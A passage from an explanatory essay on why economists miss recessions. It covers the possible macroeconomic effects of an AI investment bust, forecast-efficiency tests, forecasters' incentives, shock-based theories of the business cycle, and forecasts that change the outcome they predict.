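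It is not obvious how an AI bust would cause a recession. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn points out that the United States imports much of the equipment in its data centres. If firms stopped buying it, investment and imports would fall together, and the effect on GDP would be small. Falling share prices would also make households poorer. Chinn considers a loss of about $3 trillion and cites an estimate that households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. This would reduce consumer spending by about $80 billion, or roughly 0.4 percent. Consumer spending had grown by 2.5 percent over the previous year, so growth would slow but stay positive, unless disorder in financial markets made firms and households cut back much further.

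Debt is the most likely source of such disorder. Pringle cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that borrowers had issued $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. Pringle also quotes Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, who expects the next recession to be deeper because the government has less room to borrow. But Pearce gives no date for it and expects strong growth in 2027.

Higher interest rates are the more familiar danger. Economists expected the Fed to raise rates in December (International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026)), and most expected two or three increases within four months. The New York Fed's 12.4 percent recession probability corresponds to a spread of about one percentage point between ten-year and three-month yields. If three quarter-point increases raised the three-month yield by 0.75 points and the ten-year yield did not change, the same formula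 would give about 25 percent. The gap between ten-year and two-year yields had already narrowed to 0.19 points by 1 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising Recession Signal Risk* (2026). The yield curve could therefore invert again soon, which would provide another test of whether the spread predicts recessions.

### Have forecasters begun to overpredict recessions?

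The evidence since 2022 supports this, but there is too little of it to be sure. The table continues the Bayes calculation with the *Journal* panel's October surveys, whose 12-month windows do not overlap. It assumes the NBER will not date a peak before October 2026.

| Survey | Chance of recession within 12 months | Chance of none if the true risk was half that | Probability that the panel's odds are right |
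|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 63% | 68.5% | 35% |
| October 2023 | 48% | 76% | 27% |
| October 2024 | 26% | 87% | 24% |
| October 2025 | 33% | 83.5% | 20% |

If the panel's odds were right, the expected number of recessions over the four years was 1.7, and the chance of none was about 10 percent. Someone who began 80 percent sure the odds were right would now be about 50 percent sure. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the panel because it starts with the survey that turned out worst.

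Some of the overprediction also reflects a long-standing tendency to overstate recession risk. Sumner (2026) notes that the United States has had only four recessions since 1983, about one a decade. Even the *Journal* panel's reassuring estimate of 25 percent in July 2026 would mean a recession every four years if repeated annually. The SPF panel's usual odds of about 20 percent for distant quarters have also been too high for these calmer decades. Forecasters can therefore overstate the risk in most quarters and still fail to predict the recessions that do occur.

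The SPF panel departed from this pattern in November 2022, when it put the odds of a downturn at 46.1 percent for three quarters ahead and 43.5 percent for four, more than twice its usual figure. But the forecasts in all the surveys of that time depended on the same judgement, that the Fed could not bring inflation down without a recession, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to several.

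In the July 2026 survey, the panel put the chance of a recession within a year at 25 percent. If one began in that time, the probability that the panel's odds are right would rise from 20 percent to 34 percent.

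## Are recessions missed through forecasters' faults, or because they cannot be foreseen?

Forecasters missed most recessions, and in 2022 they predicted one that did not happen. They may have had the information they needed and used it badly, or recessions may depend on events that nobody can foresee a year ahead, in which case even a perfect forecaster would have a poor record. There is evidence for both explanations. Forecasters as a group respond too slowly to news, but correcting for this would have let them predict few of the recessions they missed.

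### Is the next revision predictable?

If a forecast already reflects everything known today, only news can change it, and nobody can know in advance whether that news will raise or lower it. So if an economist cuts a forecast of next year's growth from 3 percent to 2.5, and usually follows a cut of that size with another of 0.2 points, the economist should have gone straight to 2.3.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. It takes successive revisions to the forecast of a single event, such as growth in 2027, and fits a line:

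latest revision = a + b × previous revision + error

An efficient forecaster has a slope b of zero. A positive slope means the forecaster revises forecasts too slowly, in several steps in the same direction. A negative slope means the forecaster overreacts and then backtracks. Nordhaus compares this concept to efficiency in financial markets, where yesterday's change in a share price should not help predict today's. Of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, 50 gave a positive correlation. An and colleagues later found the same slowness in consensus forecasts around the world.

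A slow consensus doesn't prove that any individual forecaster is slow, however. Suppose two forecasters react to the same bad news in different months:

| Revision, in points | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | −1 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average forecast can fall two months in a row even if no individual forecaster cuts twice in a row, because forecasters may cut in different months. *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros* (Lahiri and Zhao, 2020) found this contrast between the average and individuals among 72 forecasters in the Blue Chip survey between 1985 and early 2020. For growth forecasts, the slope relating each revision to the previous month's was 0.42 for the consensus and −0.02 for individual forecasters. Someone who cut a forecast by a full point would typically take back only 0.02 points a month later, which is very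 close to efficient.

The individual figure pools forecasts made up to two years before the end of the target year. When Lahiri and Zhao tested each month separately, the slopes for growth were positive in every month from about October of the previous year to April of the target year, when they reached 0.39. Most recession forecasts first appear in those months, so individual forecasters may be slow when it matters most. But the slopes vary erratically from month to month, so part of this could be chance.

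It is also unclear whether forecasters would do better by revising more often. Lahiri and Zhao found that forecasters who had just revised were no more accurate than the whole group. Some economists see a sign of inattention in the Blue Chip data, where 37 percent of the monthly revisions to growth forecasts were zero, but the survey rounds forecasts to a tenth of a point, so small changes are recorded as zero.

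### How much does slow learning explain?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, found that after a shock to the economy, the error in the average forecast takes roughly six months to a year to halve. The average postwar recession lasted just over ten months, so many would be nearly over by the time the error had halved.

In 2015 the same two economists proposed a regression that compares the forecast error with the latest revision:

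actual − forecast = c + d × (forecast − previous forecast) + error

If d is positive, growth tends to turn out even lower than forecast after a cut. Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, estimated d for the SPF's average forecasts four quarters ahead. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | 1970–2019 | 1983–2019 |
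|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0.72 (0.23) | 0.51 (0.30) |
| Inflation | 1.01 (0.46) | 0.11 (0.22) |

A slope of 0.72 could mean that about 42 percent of panellists keep their old forecast each quarter. Suppose news should lower the growth forecast from 3 percent to 1 percent. The 58 percent who update go to 1 percent, and the average falls by 1.16 points, to 1.84 percent. The average is still 0.84 points too high, which is 0.72 times the 1.16-point fall.

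A user who knew the slope could correct the consensus, which would have made forecasts before recessions less wrong but rarely turned them into forecasts of recession. If the consensus started at 3 percent, it would have to fall below 1.25 percent in a single quarter before the corrected figure became negative. Before most recessions, forecasters cut their forecasts far less than that.

The slope may not reflect a lasting habit either. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor's account of a 2025 paper with Frydman, reports that the slope for inflation was 1.12 in the 1970s but 0.07 between 1980 and 2019. Frydman and Tabor conclude that the famous result comes mostly from a few years of the 1970s. Stillwagon also found that allowing for such breaks reversed the regression's conclusions, according to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026). The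 slope for growth has fallen less, but since 1983 it has not been clearly different from zero.

### Errors that a rational forecaster would make

Hajdini and Kurmann argue that when an economy switches between regimes, such as expansion and recession, even a fully informed and rational forecaster will make errors that look systematic afterwards.

Suppose everyone correctly believes that next year has an 85 percent chance of 3 percent growth and a 15 percent chance of a recession in which GDP falls by 1 percent. The best forecast of growth is the weighted average, 2.4 percent. That forecast will be 0.6 points too low if the expansion continues and 3.4 points too high if a recession comes.

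Zarnowitz found almost exactly this pattern in the forecasts of the 1970s and early 1980s. The pattern alone can't show that the forecasters did anything wrong, because it comes from sorting their forecasts by something they could not yet know.

Nordhaus's test is fairer, because it uses only what the forecaster knew at the time. But it can still mislead when a sample contains more or fewer recessions than forecasters had reason to expect, which happens often because recessions are so infrequent. Hajdini and Kurmann simulated a standard model of the economy with rational forecasters and shifts in monetary policy. The slopes found in the real surveys were not unusual enough to reject the model decisively. This only partly defends forecasters, because the model's forecasts generally differed from those the panellists made.

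### What forecasters are paid for

Forecasters could often be more accurate by copying the consensus. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) examined 23 years of forecasts that economists gave Bloomberg just before each release of US growth figures. More than 70 percent of the forecasters would have been more accurate if they had submitted the median forecast without adding their own judgement.

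In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) suggest that many forecasters work partly to attract publicity. In their model, a forecaster loses pay for inaccuracy but wins a prize for being exactly right, which is shared with everyone who made the same forecast.

Suppose 50 forecasters all know that the chance of recession is 15 percent and care only about winning a prize, which is split among those who are right. If just one of them predicts a recession, that person has a 15 percent chance of the whole prize. The other 49 have an 85 percent chance of splitting it, so each can expect 1.7 percent of the prize on average. Some of them will switch, until seven or eight predict a recession and nobody can gain by changing sides. The share of forecasters predicting a recession then roughly matches its true probability, even though they all agree on that probability.

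If forecasters cared only about accuracy, all 50 would forecast the average outcome, which is growth, and none would predict a recession. The pursuit of publicity therefore leads to more recession forecasts. The Blue Chip survey, whose publisher holds an annual dinner for the most accurate forecaster, provides some support for this. Laster and colleagues found that independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to it.

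The better-known argument is instead that incentives discourage forecasters from predicting recessions. A forecaster who misses a recession along with everyone else suffers little, while one who wrongly predicts a recession alone looks foolish. Zarnowitz wrote in 1986 that predicting a downturn is always unpopular and that doing so too early "may prove quite costly to the forecaster and his customers". In Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), Loungani adds that economists don't have money at stake in predicting downturns, and that missing one rarely ends a career.

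Suppose a forecaster loses 1 unit of reputation for a miss shared with other forecasters, loses 5 for a lone false alarm, and gains 3 for a lone correct call. The forecaster then benefits from predicting a recession only if its probability is above 5/9, or about 56 percent, but the central bank in the earlier example would want to hear about any risk above 9 percent.

The evidence conflicts on which motive is stronger. Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established, which fits the idea that newcomers are afraid to stand alone. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, explained forecasters' behavior in The University of Chicago Magazine: "What they get paid for is their reputation".

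Those forecasts came from *Business Week*, which printed the forecasters' names. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis on the SPF and got results that contradicted the earlier ones. It relates this to a difference in method between the surveys. SPF panellists answer anonymously, so they can't gain publicity from a bold forecast or be publicly embarrassed by a bad one.

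Fear for their reputations seems to explain only a small part of why forecasters miss recessions. If it were a major cause, the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) should do much better than surveys that print names, and the Fed staff, whose forecasts stay secret for years, should do better too. Both missed the same recessions as everyone else. This is a rough test, because panellists may send the SPF the number they have already given their clients, and Fed staff have superiors to worry about.

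Forecasting contests create a different distortion. When a contest asks when an event such as a recession will begin, the answers are usually scored only after the event has happened. An impatient forecaster therefore gains by exaggerating the chance of an early start, since that outcome would bring the reward soonest. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) found strong evidence of this in tournament data. This may be a reason to discount some contest forecasts of an imminent recession, but it doesn't apply to the SPF, which doesn't pay forecasters for good scores.

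### Why did forecasters miss 1990?

The recession that began after July 1990, the subject of Fintzen and Stekler's 1999 paper *Why Did Forecasters Fail to Predict the 1990 Recession?*, is a good case for separating these explanations. The economy peaked in July, before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. The invasion is the usual excuse for the missed forecasts, and it probably made the recession worse, but it can't excuse forecasters for failing to see that growth was ending anyway.

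Forecasters in 1990 had little warning from their data. *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, finds that professionals' short-term forecasts respond most to news about the unemployment rate and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. News about unemployment particularly affects forecasts of growth. If forecasters in 1990 reacted to the same news, neither rate would have alarmed them. Unemployment was 5.4 percent in January and 5.2 percent in June, and the bill rate stayed between about 7.6 and 7.9 percent. Unemployment rose to 5.5 percent in July, but that figure was not published until August.

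The SPF panel recognises recessions quickly but is slow to predict them, as a forecaster who relies on unemployment would be. The yield curve inverted in May 1989, and forecasters gave it too little weight. But Stock and Watson searched through 45 indicators and found few others that would have helped.

Forecasters may also have erred by starting with too low an estimate of the risk. Suppose the chance of a recession beginning within six months is normally 7 percent, and a forecaster sees a warning that is three times as common before recessions as at other times. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to only 18 percent. To reach 50 percent, the forecaster would need evidence about 13 times as common before recessions. Forecasters who failed to predict the 1990 recession could therefore have been responding reasonably to mixed evidence.

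After the stock market crash of October 1987, many forecasters had also expected a recession that did not come, and the SPF panel's recession odds gave a false alarm in 1988. By 1990, economists therefore had reason to distrust warnings from financial markets. The strongest criticism of forecasters in 1990 is that they ignored one useful indicator, but even that indicator did not show in which month the recession would begin.

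### Do recessions come from random shocks?

If forecasters made only modest mistakes, the rest of the failure must come from the economy itself. In 1927, the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed that pure chance can produce something very like a business cycle. He took random digits from a government lottery, added them up in overlapping groups of ten, and plotted the sums. The curve rose and fell much like an index of nineteenth-century British business activity.

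In 1933 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch compared the economy to a rocking horse that someone hits with a stick at random. The blows have no rhythm, but the horse rocks fairly regularly because of how it is built. Frisch called the blows impulses and the rocking propagation. Most modern models of the cycle work on the same principle, with shocks to oil supplies, credit or technology in place of the blows.

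To illustrate this view, suppose growth in each quarter equals its usual rate plus the effects of shocks from that quarter and the three before it, all equally important. A forecaster looking one quarter ahead already knows three of the four shocks that will affect growth. The table shows how much of the variation in growth a perfect forecaster could explain.

| Quarters ahead | Shocks already known | Variation explained |
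|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Two | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Three | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Four | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The SPF panel's skill at predicting falls in GDP declines in the same way and also disappears within a year, though it is lower throughout. A panel that made no mistakes in such an economy would still know nothing about a recession four quarters away and would keep forecasting average growth for the following year, as real panels do.

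The yield spread has some power to predict recessions a year ahead, though not much, so the view that recessions cannot be foreseen at all is too pessimistic.

### The same shock in a weaker economy

Zarnowitz accepted that shocks matter but asked why they do so much more damage at some times than at others. Large surprises can happen in any phase of the cycle, but they seem to cause large forecast errors mainly in slowdowns and recessions. He argued that a long expansion gradually uses up spare capacity. Labour, equipment and credit become more expensive, profits come under pressure, some goods run short, and investment begins to fall. These strains might end the expansion by themselves, but perhaps more often it ends because of a shock that a stronger economy would have survived.

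Suppose, using invented numbers, that shocks to annual growth follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the economy would otherwise grow by 3 percent, GDP falls only after a shock worse than −3 points, which has a 7 percent chance. If strains have already reduced underlying growth to 1 percent, GDP falls after any shock worse than −1 point, which has a 31 percent chance. The risk of recession is more than four times as high in the second case, even though the shocks are no larger.

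Zarnowitz thought forecasters should do better. He wrote that random disturbances explain their errors "only in part", because the movements of cyclical indicators repeat in ways that forecasters could use. He also mentioned the hypothesis that many econometric models fail near peaks because they assume that a given change always has the same effect, whether factories are half idle or at full capacity.

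But he did not expect precise dates. It is very hard to predict when the strains will take effect, and the timing of a random shock is unpredictable even if its consequences can be predicted. In the example, a forecaster who measured the strains perfectly could say only that the risk had risen from 7 to 31 percent. A forecaster who had to answer yes or no would still predict growth, and would miss the recession if one came.

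Oil prices provide evidence for both views. James Hamilton found in 1983 that all but one of the American recessions since the Second World War had followed a sharp rise in oil prices, which seems to strongly support the view that shocks cause recessions. However, oil also became much more expensive in 2022, and war disrupted supplies again in 2026, without a recession. Zarnowitz's account can explain the difference if the economy was less exposed in those years. But unless someone measures the exposure beforehand, his account can explain any outcome, because the exposure is inferred from whether a recession occurred.

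The 2020 recession raises the same problem. In early 2019, 42 percent of members surveyed by the National Association for Business Economics expected a recession to begin in 2020, Bloomberg News reported. They had the right year, but the pandemic makes it impossible to tell whether they had the right reasons. It is also impossible to tell whether the yield curve's inversion in 2019 was a valid warning.

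### Is there a nine-year cycle?

Beaudry, Galizia and Portier go further than Zarnowitz in *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis* (2020), arguing that booms and busts tend to produce each other. In a boom, households and firms buy houses, cars and machines. Eventually they own plenty and buy fewer, so employment falls. Fear of unemployment then makes people and lenders more cautious, which reduces spending further. Buying recovers once enough of these goods have worn out.

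The main evidence from Beaudry and colleagues is statistical. Statisticians can split any series into waves of different lengths to see which lengths account for most of its movement. If strong shocks simply faded away, no particular length should stand out. But they found that waves of about nine to ten years did stand out in American data on hours worked, unemployment and the cost of borrowing.

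That would make recessions partly predictable several years ahead, because a boom would contain the causes of the next bust. But seventy years of data contain only about seven such waves, a small sample for establishing a rhythm. American business cycles have also been far from regular, with the time from one peak to the next ranging from 18 to 146 months since 1960. Beaudry and colleagues' model needs shocks too, because without them its cycles would be much more regular than real ones. Even if they are right, a forecaster who waited for the ninth year to predict a recession would have missed those that began in 1973, 1980, 1981 and 2007.

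### Do expansions die of old age?

If strains build up with time, older expansions should be more likely to end. Diebold and Rudebusch tested this in 1990 and found that age did raise the risk before the Second World War, but they found no clear evidence that it did afterwards. In 2016, when the current expansion was almost seven years old and commentators were saying that it must end soon, Rudebusch concluded in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?* that it was no more likely to end than a younger one.

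The next table uses the NBER's dates for the twelve expansions from 1945 to 2020. It groups every month of expansion by the expansion's age at the time and counts how many expansions ended in each age group.

| Age of expansion | Months in that age range | Expansions that ended | Risk per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five years | 551 | 7 | 1.3% |
| More than five years | 219 | 5 | 2.3% |

The risk was higher in the older expansions, as Zarnowitz would expect. But the gap is only about one standard error, and with five endings in one group and seven in the other, it could easily be luck. Adding the present expansion, which had lasted 80 months by December 2026, hardly changes the ratio. Age may still raise the risk, but any effect is too small to detect in twelve expansions.

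Now suppose age has no effect at all, and every month carries a 1.2 percent risk that the expansion will end. The chance that it ends within a year is:

1 − 0.988¹² = 13.5 percent

If expansions were no more likely to end as they aged, the chance of a recession starting would be 13.5 percent in any year, whether the expansion's first or its tenth. About one expansion in four would last ten years or longer without any special cause. A forecaster would have to look almost five years ahead before a recession became more likely than not. Forecasters commonly predict a recession in 18 to 24 months, a tactic mentioned by Bloomberg News, but the chance of one beginning at any time in the next 24 months would be only 25 percent.

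In this world, an ideal forecaster would put the chance of a recession at 13.5 percent every year, and so would miss every recession because it never predicted one. Like the steady forecaster in the earlier example, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which years would have a recession. The SPF panel's record at four quarters ahead is close to this.

Although the risk of recession depends little on an expansion's age, it does vary with other conditions, which are somewhat more useful for forecasting. For example, the risk rises as the yield spread falls, a relationship that the false alarm of 2022–24 has weakened but not removed.

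### Could anyone have forecast the Depression?

Economists can use the most famous forecasting failure, that of the Great Depression, to test whether better methods would have helped. American economic activity peaked in August 1929. In October, just before the stock market crashed, Irving Fisher of Yale said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". For much of 1930, the Harvard Economic Society expected a recovery.

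In *Forecasting the Depression: Harvard versus Yale* (1988), Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro applied vector autoregressions to both groups' data to see what a modern economist would have forecast. The models did not predict the Depression either. Harvard and Yale had been consistently too optimistic, but the study found nothing in the data to show that their optimism was unreasonable at the time.

This is good evidence that Fisher and his rivals did not fail simply because they lacked modern statistics, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the Depression. A vector autoregression is estimated from past data, and the 1920s contained nothing like the waves of bank failures that began in late 1930. Someone who understood how fragile the banks were might have seen more danger than the model's forecasts implied. But they would also have had to predict that the Federal Reserve would let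 so many banks fail.

Predicting a recession is also different from predicting its depth. A recession had already begun when the stock market crashed in 1929, and forecasters late that year could have recognised it, but they could not have told from their data that it would become the worst on record. Forecasters in late 2008 also underestimated how deep the recession would be.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

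People act on forecasts, and none of these explanations considers how that can change the economy. If the Federal Reserve believes a warning and cuts interest rates in time, the recession may not come, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

Oskar Morgenstern, then an economist in Vienna, argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts are impossible in principle because people react to them. He illustrated this with the story of Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty predicts that Holmes will travel to Dover, Holmes will get off earlier. But Moriarty can foresee that, and Holmes can foresee that he will, so the reasoning never ends. A published economic forecast has the same problem, because each correction for people's reactions causes a new reaction.

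Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They showed that the chain can have an end point, a forecast that comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Suppose GDP will fall by 1 percent if nobody publishes a forecast. When someone does, the government adds half a point of growth for every point by which the forecast falls short of 2 percent:

growth = −1 + ½ × (2 − forecast)

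If the forecaster announces −1 percent, the government adds 1.5 points and GDP grows by 0.5 percent, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces zero, the government adds 1 point and growth is zero. Zero is called a fixed point because announcing zero growth produces zero growth. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such forecast exists if growth stays within limits and people's reactions are continuous, meaning a slightly different forecast never causes a sudden jump in what they do.

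Real reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. Suppose output will fall 1 percent if the government does nothing, and the government acts only when the forecast is below zero, spending enough to turn the fall into a 1 percent rise. Any forecast of a fall will then be followed by growth, and any other forecast by a fall, so no published forecast can be right.

A published forecast can prompt action that makes it wrong, and this happens more often with yes-or-no recession calls than with probabilities. Suppose the risk is 60 percent without a warning, and every 10 points of published risk prompts enough action to lower it by 5 points. A published risk of 40 percent is then correct, since 60 − 20 = 40, but no yes-or-no call would be as reliable.

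Even where a fixed point exists, the proof doesn't give the forecaster a way to find it. Finding it requires knowing how strongly the government, firms and households will react, which may be harder to predict than the recession. Some reactions also make a forecast come true, as when firms cancel investment because they have read that a slump is coming. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) worried about this, and that forecasters who were right would be accused of causing the event.

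Successful warnings could in theory explain the poor record, because recessions that policymakers prevent after a warning never enter the statistics. Suppose 20 recessions threaten, forecasters foresee ten, and policymakers prevent eight of those. The record would show 12 recessions, two of them predicted, and eight false alarms. Forecasters would seem to have predicted one recession in six, although they had foreseen half of those that threatened.

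Early warnings have been too rare for prevented recessions to explain forecasters' poor record. In An and colleagues' data, forecasters predicted a recession only 13 times by April of the year before, and eight of those were false alarms. Even if timely action had prevented a recession in all eight cases, forecasters would have foreseen only 13 of 161 threatened recessions, or 8 percent.

The argument may not apply when a forecaster sees a recession coming but predicts growth because they expect the central bank to prevent it. The published forecast then omits the risk they saw. This may have happened in some cases, but if the central bank did not prevent the recession, the forecaster was still wrong about the economy's likely path.

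### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The strongest evidence that forecasters are at fault would be a simple rule, fixed in advance and using only real-time data, that repeatedly predicted recessions they missed. The yield spread has come closest. It predicted recessions a year ahead better than the panel did, by enough to show that panellists ignored useful information but not that recessions are easy to foresee.

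An experiment could test whether incentives distort forecasts by asking the same economists for two forecasts of the same quarter, one published under their names and one kept anonymous. If fear of embarrassment discourages them from predicting recessions, the anonymous forecasts should give higher and more accurate probabilities of recession. Comparing different surveys cannot settle this, because they ask different economists different questions at different times.

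Testing Zarnowitz's view means measuring an economy's strains before a shock, then seeing whether similar shocks do more damage where the strains were greater. Chinn and Ferrara's work on debt payments comes close, though their measure succeeds for the United States in 2024 and fails for Canada. Testing a measure chosen beforehand against a few more such shocks would provide much better evidence than another explanation of the last one.

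To find out whether a warning prevented a recession, forecasters would need to publish both their overall forecast and one that assumes policy does not change. The Bank of England did something like this in late 2022, when it published two projections based on different interest rates, so anyone could later check that a change in policy had not saved the economy.

The view that recessions are unforeseeable is the hardest to confirm, because a failed search for warning signs never proves that there were none. Refuting it is easier but requires many recessions. A worthless method with a one-in-five chance of catching each recession by luck would catch at least two out of three about 10 percent of the time, but at least five out of nine only about 2 percent of the time. Pooling countries provides more cases, but many of those recessions stem from the same crisis, as in 2009.
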